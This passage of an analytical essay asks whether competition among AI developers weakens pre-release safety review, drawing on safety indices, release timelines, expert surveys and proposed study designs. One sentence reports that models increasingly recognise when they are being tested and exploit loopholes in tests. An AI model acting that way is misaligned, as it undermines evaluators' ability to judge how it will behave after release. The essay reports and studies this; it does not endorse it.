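Google, Meta and Alibaba, which had large businesses long before the chatbot race, average 1.4 for safety, while the six younger developers average 1.2. This difference is small compared with the spread among the younger companies, which have the two best scores and the three worst. Neither index scores Microsoft, so the comparison of incumbents with start-ups is incomplete.

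The three developers with the highest safety scores are also among the leaders in AI capability. They may be more careful because a lead gives them time, which would fit the idea that trailing companies cut corners. But they also have more money for testing, and their models are more dangerous, so there is more to test. The scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Changes over time aren't clear evidence of an effect from competition either. Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh, although both faced much the same rivals. For the first time, xAI also didn't answer the institute's survey, which probably lowered its grade because answering is one of the 37 indicators.

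The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute had no way to verify what companies said about themselves. For safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute used indicators and evidence from SaferAI, which also produced Stelling and colleagues' scores, so it is unsurprising that Anthropic came first in both, and the agreement adds little confidence in either ranking. Stelling and colleagues also found that seven of the twelve frameworks they examined scored zero for involving internal auditors, who could check safety decisions and challenge a launch independently of the people responsible for the product.

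### Late system cards and frequent releases

The safety index does not measure how late a system card appears or how often a developer releases models. The known delays do not differ clearly between large and small companies. OpenAI's delay ranged from zero days for GPT-4 to 87 days for GPT-4o, while Google and xAI each published a card weeks late in 2025. Some of the delays became known because critics complained about them, so they cannot be used to estimate how long developers usually take.

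Model releases have become much more frequent. OpenAI launched GPT-4o 14 months after GPT-4, with one notable update in between. In 2025 it released at least eight language models, from o3-mini in January to GPT-5.2 in December. In the autumn of 2026 Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, and Anthropic released at least four models in ten weeks. Established and younger companies now seem to release models at a similar pace.

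A high pace can reduce the review each model gets, even if nobody decides to weaken it. A team that tests eight models a year instead of two has a quarter of the time for each, unless it grows, works faster or can reuse earlier results.

Competition is a likely reason for the faster pace, but the technology has also changed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. Developers can therefore improve a model without training a new one from scratch, and would probably release updates more often even without rivals.

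### What experts believe

In the *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Two weeks of testing may therefore reveal less about a model in 2026 than they would have in 2023. This weakens the argument that faster tools justify shorter testing, since a company can get results sooner and still know less about how the model will behave after release.

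The same experts also found that in 2025 several companies added safeguards before releasing models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, although most such measures remained voluntary.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts more directly about competition. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing one another's reasons. The experts considered 24 AI risks, including "competitive dynamics", a race between developers or states that makes unsafe releases more likely.

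Experts gave this risk an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments added no new precautions, and about a 7% chance if they took practical, cost-effective ones. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, though the financial threshold is far easier to reach.

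The fall from 16.6% to 7% was among the largest for any risk, perhaps because experts consider racing relatively easy to restrain. Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk with a high starting estimate also has more room to fall.

These figures provide little evidence about whether competition weakens review. The definition given to the experts already stated that racing increases the risk of unsafe releases, so they were estimating how much harm it would do. Experts also gave estimates only for risks within their own expertise, and people who study AI races may be unusually worried about them. When everyone on the panel chose their three greatest concerns from the 24 risks, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

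The expert assessments also share contributors. Han co-wrote both the race experiment and the Delphi study. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI worked on the Delphi study, the *International AI Safety Report* and the scoring of safety frameworks. Agreement between these works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

### A comparison that could isolate competition

To find the effect of competition, researchers would need to compare decisions made with and without a rival, which is fairly easy in a laboratory. Fernández Domingos and Han could randomly assign some participants to develop the technology alone, with the same speeds and risks but a prize that depended only on their own progress. If these participants made fewer unsafe moves than those with a rival, competition would be the cause. Another group could have a rival but always share the prize equally, which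 would show how much of the effect comes from wanting to win. The game would also be more realistic if a setback cost other people money.

Researchers can't randomly assign competitors to real companies, but an unexpected launch can serve a similar purpose. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, other developers were at different stages of testing their own models. A researcher could measure how much of the original test plan developers completed for models still in testing that day, then compare the results with those for models the same developers had finished testing shortly before. OpenAI's o3-mini would probably belong in the comparison group, and its deep research tool might belong in the group still being tested. Two products from one company would provide very little evidence, so the study would need many launches and several developers.

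The researcher would also have to choose the right outcome to measure. Three measures would each be more informative than the length of testing: the share of planned tests completed, the number of times executives overruled reviewers, and the number of serious faults users found after release.

Such a study would still have weaknesses. Developers may hear rumours of a rival's launch and start hurrying before it happens. An unexpected launch may also make executives rush everything, including products that do not compete with the new model. Those products would then be a poor comparison group, and the effect of competition would look smaller than it was. Hill and Stein's approach suggests a partial remedy in looking for developers with less reason to care about being first. IBM might be one, since its customers seem to value documentation.

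Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, used a simulation because it is hard to study what would have happened under different conditions. Six imaginary AI developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product, and respond to customers, investors, regulators and the press. The researchers used the simulation to study whether test questions should stay secret, and they describe it as a source of hypotheses. Someone could use the same software to remove competitors one at a time and see how safety budgets change. The results would depend heavily on the designers' assumptions and on any language models used to play the companies.

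The METR staff who work inside Anthropic are better placed to collect real data. They could record each test plan before a rival's launch and note which planned tests Anthropic dropped afterwards. If OpenAI gives its evaluators similar access, the combined records would cover two companies that respond to many of the same launches.
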